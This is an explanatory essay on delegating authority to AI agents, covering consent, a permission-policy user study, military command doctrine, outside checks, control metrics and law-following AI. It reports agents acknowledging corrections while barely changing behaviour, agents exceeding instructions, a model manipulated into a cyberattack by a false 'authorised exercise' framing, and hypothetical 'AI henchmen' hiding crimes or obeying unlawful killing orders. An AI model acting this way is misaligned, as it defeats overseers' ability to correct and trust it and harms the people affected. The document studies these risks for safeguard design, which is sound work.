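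*Revocable* means that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, though withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. Withdrawal also has to take effect. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that two Californians sued Perplexity in November 2026, alleging that its Comet browser kept sending the company the address of every page they visited after they had switched off a setting meant to prevent this. They sued under American privacy statutes, not the GDPR. No court has ruled on the allegations, and IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* points out that part of the dispute will be about what the company told users the setting covered.

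### Can an agent accept terms for its user?

Many websites use a box marked "I agree" to request consent, and an AI agent can tick it for the user. Whether that binds the user depends on what the consent is for.

In American contract law, consent depends mostly on outward appearances. A website has to make its terms reasonably noticeable, and the customer has to do something that clearly shows agreement, but she doesn't have to read the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that users could see only by scrolling down past the download button.

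As the rules on implied authority suggest, a supplier could probably hold the toner firm to ordinary terms that its agent accepted, but perhaps not to a clause unrelated to toner. It isn't clear how courts should decide whether terms were noticeable when a program accepted them. An agent that reads a page's underlying code may find terms that no human would notice, while one that works from screenshots may miss small print that a person would also miss.

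Some terms forbid the agent's own conduct. If Supplier B's conditions ban automated purchasing, an agent that clicks "I agree" may commit the firm to a contract and breach it at the same time. Similarly, an agent that ticks "I am over 18" or "I am not a robot" on its user's behalf may be making a false statement of fact.

European data-protection law requires consent to reflect a person's actual wishes. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box didn't give valid consent to tracking cookies, partly because the user might never have read the text beside it. An agent that accepts every cookie banner raises the same doubt. A company relying on consent must also prove it, whereas an American customer usually can't escape a contract by showing that she didn't read it. A user could perhaps authorise her agent in advance to accept one stated use of her data on one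 named site, but an instruction to "accept whatever gets you through" would be neither informed nor specific. Refusing optional tracking is the safer default for agents, because refusal doesn't require valid consent.

EU consumer law instead limits the effect of the click. A standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her disadvantage. This holds whether she or her agent accepted the term. For online purchases, the seller must also make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges that she will have to pay, usually by labelling the button "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Whether an agent's click counts as *her* acknowledgement is unsettled. Consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, which would let them undo many of an agent's mistakes. None of these protections would help the toner firm,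 because it buys for business.

An agent's click on "Accept and order" could form a contract for toner but not be valid consent to track the person it buys for. A designer should have the agent decide on the purchase and the tracking separately, even when a website combines them in one button.

### Approving each act or setting rules in advance

Agents that consult the user before finishing a task overstep less often, but a user who has to approve everything may stop reading and click "Allow" out of habit, a problem called approval fatigue. Rules set in advance avoid the interruptions, but they apply even to cases nobody foresaw when writing them.

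*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the alternatives on 113 adults in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, set in a day that included sorting email and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

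One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run automatically and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants in the last group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

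| Who decided | Participants | Average number of requests | Overreaching actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The 14.5-point gap with the group that had model review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the required actions through.

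The rules failed mainly because most of them put off the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and 15 ran automatically. Even for private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach without blocking anything useful, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

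When asked, participants in the rule-writing group approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided every case. Part of that gap could arise because people who had chosen "never" received no requests, leaving the more permissive ones to answer. But this can't explain the whole gap, because 60.4% of all overreaching actions in the rule-writing group went ahead even when the automatic outcomes are included. Yan doesn't establish why these participants approved so many.

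The results aren't evidence of approval fatigue either. The group that answered the most requests blocked the most overreach, and the session lasted only about 11 minutes. Fatigue might appear after weeks of real use, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment also involved no real money or data. Assignment wasn't fully random, because late in recruitment Yan assigned new participants only to the rule-writing group. The gap was at least as large among people recruited before that change, though only 16 had written rules.

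These approved actions are also hard to call overreach in law. Yan counted an action as overreaching if the original tasks didn't require it. But a user who reads "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and clicks "Allow" has given express authority for that purchase, so an agent that buys it stays within its authority. The experiment measured how readily people extend an agent's authority when it asks, which is worrying if the agent asks for things they don't need. Even with the user's approval, the other consents may be missing. When participants let the assistant read their private messages, the people who had written to them hadn't consented.

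Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a firm needs to judge its permission settings by looking at what managers approved, not by asking them whether they are happy with the settings.

For the toner agent, the firm should approve routine orders from the two approved suppliers in advance, because the $500 cap limits the damage. It should forbid what the agent never needs to do, such as reading employees' private messages. The agent then rarely has to ask, and a manager who gets two requests a month is more likely to read them than one who gets two an hour. Each request should state what she would be agreeing to. For the subscription that Supplier A offered in December, the request should say "$40 a month for 12 months, $480 in total, continuing after my authority ends" rather than "Approve $40 toner order?"

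## What does military command offer as a model for directing AI agents?

A manager whose AI agent for buying toner sends her two requests a month has time to read them, but an officer whose unit is under fire may get far more requests than she can answer, or none because the radio has failed. Armed forces have always had to delegate in such conditions, and they still expect someone to be accountable for the result. If a platoon attacks the wrong bridge, investigators can name the officer who ordered the attack and the one who picked the route.

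People who design AI agents also want them to cope with events that nobody foresaw, while a named person answers for what they do. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine on the five elements of command: responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. A commander can't assume that a subordinate will use delegated authority well, which is why armies spend years training officers.

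### Detailed orders and mission command

Suppose a colonel wants medical supplies in a village by dusk. She could give the convoy's captain a detailed order that fixes the route, the speed and the halts. He then needs skill but little discretion, and if a bridge is down he has to call her. Or she could tell him what the supplies are for, when they have to arrive and which areas to avoid, and let him choose the route. Armies call this second approach mission command. It goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army and is now NATO's main philosophy of command, although Western armies differ considerably in how they practise it.

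A machine needs less ability to follow the detailed order, because it only has to keep to the route, notice that the bridge is down, and stop or call. Most of the toner grant works this way. But if the plan fails and the call doesn't get through, the machine can do nothing useful.

Mission command demands much more of the machine, which has to work out which other routes would serve the purpose, compare their risks, and recognise which of the colonel's limits she would relax. It can rely only on what its designers and commander have managed to put into it, whereas a human captain learns to make these judgements partly by training with her. He can also lose his career over a bad decision, and he has a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order.

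### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on the role of machines in the use of force. It covers semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must build both so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever force is used.

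Under the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons systems, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding whether, where and for how long to switch on a weapon that picks its own targets, instead of approving every shot. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

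The safeguards include limits on where a weapon may operate and a way to stop it, according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 2023 text also says that a weapon must end an engagement or get further input from the operator if it can't complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A toner agent under the same rule would cancel a $550 order or ask the manager, rather than place the order because she would probably agree.

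These requirements may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Anyone designing to the directive should check which version is in force.

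The directive applies to weapon systems, but many military AI agents will never fire a weapon. They collect reports, suggest targets and propose which unit should strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Whether to do so has become a more pressing question because American targeting doctrine was revised in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the revised doctrine foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

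### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to turn rules of engagement into software. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he described an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the weapon and the software that plans an attack, and checks every proposed use of force.

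Programmers write the law of war and the rules of engagement as constraints of two types. A prohibition rules out force in certain circumstances, for example against a protected cultural site. An obligation calls for force, for example against a certain kind of target in a certain area. The governor permits force only if

*no prohibition applies and at least one obligation applies.*

The robot therefore does not fire unless someone has given it a reason to. If both conditions are met, the governor estimates the harm to civilians from each available weapon and firing position, and blocks the attack if every option would cause more harm than the target's military value justifies.

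In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The fighters would be legitimate targets elsewhere, but firing into the cemetery is prohibited, so the governor keeps the drone from firing.

Ordinary software can apply this logic reliably, but establishing the facts is harder. A map shows where the cemetery is, but the robot has to interpret what it senses to tell whether a man standing there is a fighter or a mourner. If it gets that wrong, the governor will apply the correct rule to a situation that doesn't exist. The governor also only limits what the robot does, and doesn't help it understand what its commander wants.

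### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues address that second problem. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons has centred on "meaningful human control", which they define as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They object that this needs a reliable radio link, which an enemy can jam, and that it loses the speed armies want these systems for. They instead propose "meaningful human command", in which the commander states her intent and sets limits, and the machine chooses the means.

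They took the phrase from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it somewhat differently. Devitt modelled her proposal on the advance care directives that patients sign in case they later can't speak for themselves. A commander would likewise approve well-defined actions in advance for a range of situations.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their own version with a fictional rescue. A soldier needs urgent surgery, and anti-aircraft weapons make a helicopter too risky, so his commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the second runs partly under trees, and the third is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander chooses the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above normal. If changing route would add more than 5% to the expected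 travel time, it must notify her and make a recommendation.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message hasn't got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway round and replies that she approves. The soldier reaches the hospital.

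To build such a vehicle, engineers would have to put the commander's intent into a form that a machine can act on. Hepworth and colleagues recognise this and suggest Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary for teams of people and machines, but they don't write out an encoding. One for this order might look like this:

| What the commander wanted | What the software would need |
|---|---|
| The soldier in surgery | A destination and a condition for having finished |
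| The route under the trees | A planned path |
| Concealment before speed | A rule for choosing between routes when the two conflict |
| A report if detection becomes likelier | A threshold and an estimate to compare with it |
| Notice of a long detour | New travel time ≤ 1.05 × planned travel time, or else a message |
| An answer to "What if you can't reach me?" | Nothing, because she didn't cover this |

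If the planned journey takes 40 minutes, the vehicle may add two minutes without telling her, and the detour exceeds that limit by 48 seconds. Someone still has to decide whether time lost to dust counts towards the same two minutes. If it doesn't, several small delays could add up to a long one without triggering a message.

In the last row, which matters most, the commander asked the vehicle to notify her but didn't tell it to wait for permission. A captain with the same order might send his message and drive on, or stop until she replied. Hepworth and colleagues seem to treat 5% as the limit of the vehicle's authority, since they call the detour "originally unapproved". On that reading, the case resembles the emergency exception in agency law, and the commander's reply resembles ratification.

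A designer can't learn from either comparison which limits the vehicle should be allowed to exceed when the radio fails. If it can exceed all of them, an enemy can widen its authority by jamming its signal, but if it can exceed none, the soldier may die behind a fallen tree for the sake of 48 seconds. The commander would do better to mark each limit as firm or flexible before the vehicle leaves. For instance, she might allow a 10% delay if the vehicle can't reach her by radio, but forbid it to cross open ground under any circumstances.

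Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise a 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker, who had examined whether the principles of mission command could apply to machines:

| Principle | Could it apply to a machine, according to Bunker? | And according to Hepworth and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting risk | Yes | Yes |
| Following mission orders | Depends on the context | Yes |
| Acting on the commander's intent | Depends on the context | Yes |
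| Using disciplined initiative | Depends on the context | Yes, if someone sets the bounds |
| Sharing an understanding of the mission | Depends on the context | Yes, as a working model of the mission |
| Trusting each other | No | No |

The four upgrades are hard to accept on this evidence, which is a story invented for the work, in which the machine understands its orders and everything turns out well. The same work acknowledges elsewhere that researchers have not measured, formalised or even defined a machine's understanding. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on office tasks, without the dangers of combat, and the agents exceeded their instructions in about a fifth of runs.

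### Oktenli's three gaps

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli would rely less on the machine's understanding. He argues that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but provides no mechanism to make anyone exercise it before a machine acts. He finds three gaps.

One problem is speed. If a system acts by default while an officer watches, it may finish before she can react, leaving her responsible for an act she never had a chance to decide on. Oktenli proposes making the system wait for a fixed period before any high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives. With a 30-second window, an officer who needs 40 seconds to decide loses the opportunity to strike, but the system does not strike without her approval.

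This is a good rule for a missile, because holding fire usually leaves things as they were. It suits the ambulance less well, because stopping on an exposed track endangers the passenger. A designer therefore has to work out what "inaction" means for each task. An enemy who can block the authorisation can also keep the system from ever acting, though this is usually better than letting him make it fire.

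Another gap is that people can persuade a machine to abandon its restraint. Oktenli cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers convinced the developer's model it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and it then carried out most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations. He would keep the model's own safeguards but put the binding check outside the model, at the point of action, so that persuading the model would not be enough to get past it. Hardware that the model doesn't control could make the check harder to bypass.

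The toner firm's purchasing server does the same thing on a small scale. It will block a $700 purchase if the limit is $500, whatever a supplier's web page says. But an outside check can still fail if it gets its facts from the model. Suppose the rule forbids strikes on hospitals, and an attacker has tricked the model into classifying a hospital as a fuel depot. If the model fills in the "type of target" field, the check will allow the strike. The check needs its own source of information, such as a list of protected sites that the model can't edit.

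The remaining gap is that steps that are harmless on their own can add up to harm. The toner agent might change the delivery address on the firm's account, then the contact email, then order $400 of cartridges. Each step looks routine, but together they are a theft. Oktenli proposes giving a machine less freedom when the stakes are higher. The machine could reposition a sensor by itself, but a person would have to approve a strike near a power station or a clinic. Depending on the stakes and how reliable its inputs are, the machine would act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort.

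Scaling autonomy in this way is sensible, but the machine can still carry out a harmful sequence without asking if every step is low-stakes. To catch the theft, the check would have to cover the earlier steps as well as the next one.

Oktenli studies how authority is governed in autonomous systems. He describes requirements for a mechanism but reports no test of one, so it is unknown how often such checks would stop a bad action or block a good one.

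### Genuine orders and absorbed corrections

Even if an outside check works perfectly and the order is genuine, the agent may still do the wrong thing. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways commanders could lose control of AI agents, several of which involve no breach of authority.

An agent can misread an authentic order. For example, an officer might tell drones to watch a river crossing and report threats, and an enemy might plant a false intelligence report that makes fishing boats look like an assault force. The drones would then count the boats as threats. A valid signature on the order wouldn't show that the drones understood it as the officer meant it. Sahoo would have officers write down what they mean by a set of sample orders and then compare the agent's interpretations with what they wrote, including in situations that testers have deliberately manipulated.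 That comparison requires measuring how far apart two meanings are, which is itself a semantic check.

An agent can also absorb a correction, which means accepting it formally while barely changing what it does. An agent that replans after each instruction may fit the correction into its old plan. Sahoo measures this with a ratio:

*correction impact = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour.*

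Say the toner agent buys everything from Supplier A, and the manager tells it to split its orders evenly between two suppliers. It replies "Understood" but then buys 90% from Supplier A. She wanted a shift of 50 percentage points and got 10, so the ratio of actual to requested change is 0.2. If she read only the reply, she would think the agent had obeyed. Revoking its authority would work, but she would lose an agent she only wanted to redirect.

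In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data. Three come to believe there is a valuable target nearby. The commander tells all eight to disregard it, and one of the three acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it. Monitoring software detects the shortfall and limits all the drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and everything is back to normal 45 minutes into the mission.

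The software bases these restrictions on a control score, which equals the lowest of six measures, so good results on five can't make up for a bad one. The scenario's numbers are slightly inconsistent. At the start, a correction ratio of 0.92 enters the score as 0.92, but later a ratio of 0.4 enters as 0.67. On the first scale, the score would have fallen to 0.40 rather than 0.58, and 0.40 is the border of a level at which the drones may only protect themselves unless someone authorises each further action. A real system would need thresholds based on experiments. Someone would also have to express the intended change as a number, which is easy for sensor time but hard for an order such as "Be more careful near the school."

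Sahoo has a better-developed answer than Oktenli to the problem of harmless steps that add up to harm. Every action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent must stop and ask once its total reaches a budget set by the commander. In the scenario, each of the eight drones has a budget of 5, and the whole group has 25. The separate budgets add up to 40, so the group limit prevents the drones from jointly doing too much, as the toner agent's sub-agents could. But the budget wouldn't catch the toner theft, because changing an address is easy to undo and would score low.

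### Who decides what the commander sees?

Most of these remedies assume that a person decides the important questions once the system stops to ask. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that an agent may already have made much of the decision by then.

Davidovic is concerned with language-model agents that combine battlefield data. Older software asked for human input at points that programmers had fixed in advance, such as when its confidence dropped below a threshold, but an agent can decide whether to ask. If it is unsure about a vehicle, it can send another drone to look, or recall that tree shade once altered the colour of a similar vehicle and go ahead with lower confidence. She adds that even when programmers write rules for when the agent must ask, a language model may interpret those rules.

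That last point applies to instructions in a prompt but not to a check outside the model, which can force a pause regardless of the agent's reasoning. Her main argument is harder to answer, because it concerns what the agent shows the officer after the pause. An officer who receives three possible targets with a summary of the evidence for each can reject all three, but can't consider a fourth that the agent discarded or a report it left out because it rated the source unreliable.

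Davidovic compares her to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer didn't mention his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. On this view, a final signature isn't enough, because human judgement counts only if it is a meaningful part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another.

She considers two other places where human judgement might come in. The first is design and testing, but she thinks the intentions of the people who do this are too remote to explain a particular strike after the agent has set its own sub-goals and updated its memory. The second is monitoring the agent as it works. But the agent handles so much data so fast that people would need another AI system to monitor it, and they would then be judging that system's reports instead of the evidence about the target.

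Commanders have long depended on staff to filter information. But a human intelligence officer uses her own judgement when she leaves out a report, and a superior can ask her why and discipline her. If an AI agent does her job, the commander is still answerable, but no human may have judged the evidence that mattered. Accountability and human judgement usually go together in an army of people, and the case for using command as a model for AI depends on keeping both.

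It's unclear how far this has already happened. Davidovic uses Anduril's Lattice, a battle-management platform, as her example of the task, but notes that there's no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. She concludes that such agents can't justifiably do this work in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. Since she thinks a ban is unrealistic, she recommends that governments stop treating human sign-off as a central safeguard where it can't be effective. She also wants them to invest in testing, require some rules that no language model interprets, and limit how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome.

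The toner firm faces a mild version of this problem. If its agent asks the manager to choose between two cartridges without mentioning a cheaper third, she hasn't really chosen the purchase, even though she approved it.

### What testers could establish

In an August 2026 paper on improving the testing of agents in command and control, Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mostly American, British and NATO. They found that these practices rest on assumptions that agents undermine. Testers usually assume, for example, that a system stays the same until someone changes its software. But an agent that remembers last week's operations may behave differently this week even if its software has not changed. An accurate test result can therefore be a poor guide to what the agent will do in the field.

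Richard and colleagues don't think anyone can currently support a broad claim such as "This agent follows its commander's intent." They propose narrower claims that testers might be able to support, and several of these are relevant to the objections to command.

In a bounded mission, the army would trust the agent for one role under stated conditions, as engineers approve a self-driving car for certain roads, speeds and weather. War is harder to describe in advance than traffic, because an enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out.

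Testers would judge the whole sequence of an agent's steps as well as the result. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes to move a maintenance team and a unit protecting the main attack, which starts in an hour. A conventional test might class both moves as "unit reassignment" and examine only one. Testing sequences would also address Oktenli's worry that harmless steps can combine to cause harm, provided that the testers think of the harmful combinations.

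Software would enforce some rules by checking high-consequence actions before they take effect, much as Arkin and Oktenli suggest. Engineers can sometimes prove in advance that such a rule will hold, but only if it sets a precise limit, such as "Never assign a unit outside this area", rather than a general aim, such as "Support the main attack".

*Variation between runs.* Testers would give the agent the same task many times, with the same starting memory, to learn how much its behaviour normally varies. Without this, they could not tell a real change from chance.

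The closest answer to absorbed corrections is to require that a correction reach every plan, summary and sub-agent that relied on the old memory, in time to matter. The agent also has to recognise which of two conflicting memories is now valid. If the manager tells the toner agent that the office now has one printer instead of two, a tester would check whether the agent changes next month's forecast as well as repeating the new number.

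Misread orders remain difficult to identify. In another scenario, an agent reorders a commander's priorities. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misunderstood what she wanted, and the new list would look the same either way. Detailed logs would help investigators identify the information the agent used, but Richard and colleagues caution that a log doesn't prove which item caused the change.

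Some evidence can come only from real use. The army could keep a frozen copy of the agent that testers approved, give it a sample of the fielded agent's inputs, and compare the two agents' responses. An approval would lapse under conditions set in advance, and a named person would be responsible for each risk that testing couldn't resolve. The toner firm could adopt the same rule cheaply by retesting its agent whenever the provider changes the model and making one manager responsible for the retests.

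Richard and colleagues did no experiments with agents to test these proposals. They also leave human supervision largely outside their assessment, so they don't answer Davidovic's objection. They do suggest recording how often operators reject an agent's recommendations and why, since an officer who approves almost everything has in effect handed the decision to the agent. An army could test Davidovic's objection directly with an exercise in which some officers choose targets from an agent's summary and others from human analysts' summary of the same raw reports. If the two groups chose differently, the likely reason would be the agent's selection of evidence, even though an officer had approved every target.

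## Should an agent refuse an instruction that its principal had no lawful power to give?

Nobody can delegate a power they don't have, whether to a soldier, an employee or an AI agent. An officer may have excellent evidence for choosing a target and still have no right to order the strike. Similarly, if a purchasing manager may commit at most $5,000 of the firm's money, she can't authorize the AI agent that buys toner to spend $9,000, however clearly she writes the instruction.

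The manager's $9,000 order would exceed her authority without breaking any law. The firm's director could approve it, so the agent should ask him. Nobody at the firm could approve an order to forge invoices, so asking the director wouldn't help. An order to spend $480 on cartridges a month before the firm replaces its printers is unwise, but the manager is entitled to waste money within the limits of her job. The agent should warn her and, if she insists, place the order. A designer has to distinguish these cases, because an agent that trusts its own judgement too much may treat every bad decision as unauthorised.

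Government officials who exceed their powers often break the law by doing so. A firm can raise the limit on its manager's authority, but a police chief can't authorise officers to search a house if the law requires a judge's warrant.

*Law-Following AI* (2025) quotes a rule that a human agent needn't follow instructions that are unlawful or that "exceed the legal limits on the principal's right to direct action". This rule lets the agent refuse but doesn't require it to. A human buyer has a further reason not to forge invoices, because she could go to prison even if her manager ordered it. The toner agent has no such reason unless someone builds one in.

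### Duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI*, a *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that designers make AI agents loyal to their principals but unwilling to break the law for them. It also proposes that the law place duties directly on the agents. The law currently places none on them, so *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares the sentence "AIs should follow the law" to "cows should follow the law".

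To solve this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose a new category, the "legal actor". An entity is a legal actor if the law treats some actions as the entity's own and imposes duties on it. It needn't have any rights, so it needn't be a legal person. They point out that the law already protects small children and even corpses while imposing few or no duties on them. They see no reason why an entity couldn't have duties without rights, provided that it can read a law and adjust its behaviour. We don't blame a knife for a stabbing, they write, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

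Many laws apply only to someone who acted with a certain state of mind, such as intent to deceive, and whether software has mental states is controversial. O'Keefe and colleagues propose several solutions. A court could infer intent from the agent's instructions and written reasoning, much as it infers a person's intent from what she did and wrote. Or lawmakers could drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI agents. Suppose the toner agent falsely tells Supplier A that Supplier B has offered the same cartridges for $150. Under the second approach, a court would ask whether the statement was false and whether a reasonable person with the agent's information would have expected it to cause harm, without having to decide whether the agent meant to lie.

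Developers and users would have their own duty, in addition to the agent's, to make sure that their agents follow the law, and could be liable if they didn't. For government AI agents, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress pay for an agent only after it passes a specified test of law-following. Congress could also make official acts by untested agents void, which would take away the agent's legal power as well as its permission.

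O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal concerns future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. They don't want these agents to obey every law perfectly, and they care far more about criminal and constitutional law than about minor regulations. They are confident about requiring obedience to law only where an agent exercises government power, such as surveillance, prosecution or running a prison. They are undecided about private firms, which fines and lawsuits already do much to keep within the law, so the toner agent is a marginal case for them.

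### AI henchmen

They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its principal and cares about the law only because breaking it could cause the principal trouble. A henchman may obey the law most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, but it breaks the law when it expects the benefit to its principal to outweigh the harm.

O'Keefe and colleagues take this contrast from legal philosophy. Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge, described a "bad man" who looks at the law only to predict what will happen to him. H. L. A. Hart, a British philosopher, described people who take the "internal point of view", meaning they treat a rule as a reason for acting and for judging what others do. A designer can't easily show that software has the attitude Hart described, but could try to make it behave as if it did.

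An AI henchman might serve a criminal better than a human one. It wouldn't testify against its boss in return for a lighter sentence, its owner could erase its memory, and it wouldn't take impulsive risks. It could also hide its crimes from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for such agents if the law does nothing, because any limit on what an agent will do is a disadvantage for the person using it.

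They worry most about governments. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have had a duty to refuse the order, even if the president was immune from prosecution, and could have gone to prison for obeying it. A leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them usually refuse. Replacing them with AI agents that obey unlawful orders would remove that obstacle.

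In their other main example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil-rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he can't sue the agent, because the statute applies only to a "person", and he can't sue the state, because it is immune in the scenario. Lawmakers could fix this by letting prisoners sue the government directly, as O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest. The prisoner could then be compensated, but he would have kept his sight only if the agent had refused to forge the note.

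### The soldier's rule

The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders developed largely as a limit on the defense of following orders. Lieutenant William Calley raised that defense when an American court-martial tried him for murdering civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, and he was convicted. In 1973 the Court of Military Appeals upheld his conviction and the test that the defense fails if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful. Calley's lawyers had wanted a more lenient test that would protect even the least intelligent soldiers.

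The statute of the International Criminal Court has a comparable rule for war crimes and similar offences. A subordinate can rely on an order as a defence only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he didn't know it was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

A soldier may obey an order unless it is obviously illegal, because the officer who gave it can answer for it. An AI agent can be in the same position if its log shows who gave the order and that person can be held to account. But a designer first has to decide to whom the illegality must be obvious. A language model may know more law than most lawyers, so if the test is what is obvious to the model, it could refuse orders over breaches that no soldier or office manager would have noticed. A designer who wants a narrow rule for refusal should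 keep the test of what is obvious to a person of ordinary sense.

The comparison with soldiers also has a weakness, because copies of one model tend to share its mistakes. The thousands of soldiers in an army judge an order separately, so a few are likely to refuse an unlawful one even if most obey. If a model fails to recognise an unlawful order, every copy may carry it out, and if it wrongly rejects a lawful one, the whole force may stop.

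### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

AI developers already tell their models whose instructions to follow and when to refuse. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions in five levels:

1. root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation;
2. system rules, which OpenAI can change for a particular product or group of users;
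3. instructions from the developer, the customer who builds a product on the model;
4. instructions from the user;
5. guidelines, which even an implied wish can override.

Web pages and the output of other programs have no authority by default. For the toner agent, the company that built it would be the developer and the purchasing manager would be the user, while a supplier's web page would have no authority over it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI put root rules above its own system messages in September 2025. The notes on the August 2026 revision list no change to the ranking.

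OpenAI describes its root rules as mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could "violate laws". In the early 2025 version, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, OpenAI wrote more directly that its models "must not engage in illegal activity". A manager therefore can't get round the rule by telling the toner agent that the director approved the forged invoices. But OpenAI also forbids its models to adopt the aim of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". The agent should decline to forge the invoices, but it shouldn't report the manager to the tax office.

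Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In an early constitution, its name for a similar document, it told its Claude models to prefer the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity" (quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues). The constitution it published in January 2026 lists three principals: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that OpenAI calls developers) and users. Claude is generally meant to trust them in that order, but the hierarchy isn't strict, because users have some protections that operators can't remove. For example, an operator can't have Claude take clearly illegal action against the users it is serving.

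Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats respect for law as one value among several and adds a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic compares this refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, and wants Claude to refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. An illegitimate act can be legal, so this duty could still apply if the law changed to permit the act, whereas a rule based on legality would no longer forbid it.

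Both documents rank people by their relationship to the model, not by the office they hold. Suppose the purchasing manager tells the toner agent to use only two suppliers, and an intern later types into the same conversation that it may use any supplier. Both are users, and under the Model Spec a later message normally supersedes an earlier one at the same level, so a literal reading would let the intern overrule the manager. The firm can prevent this by putting the limit in the developer's instructions or, better, by checking its own record of who may approve what.

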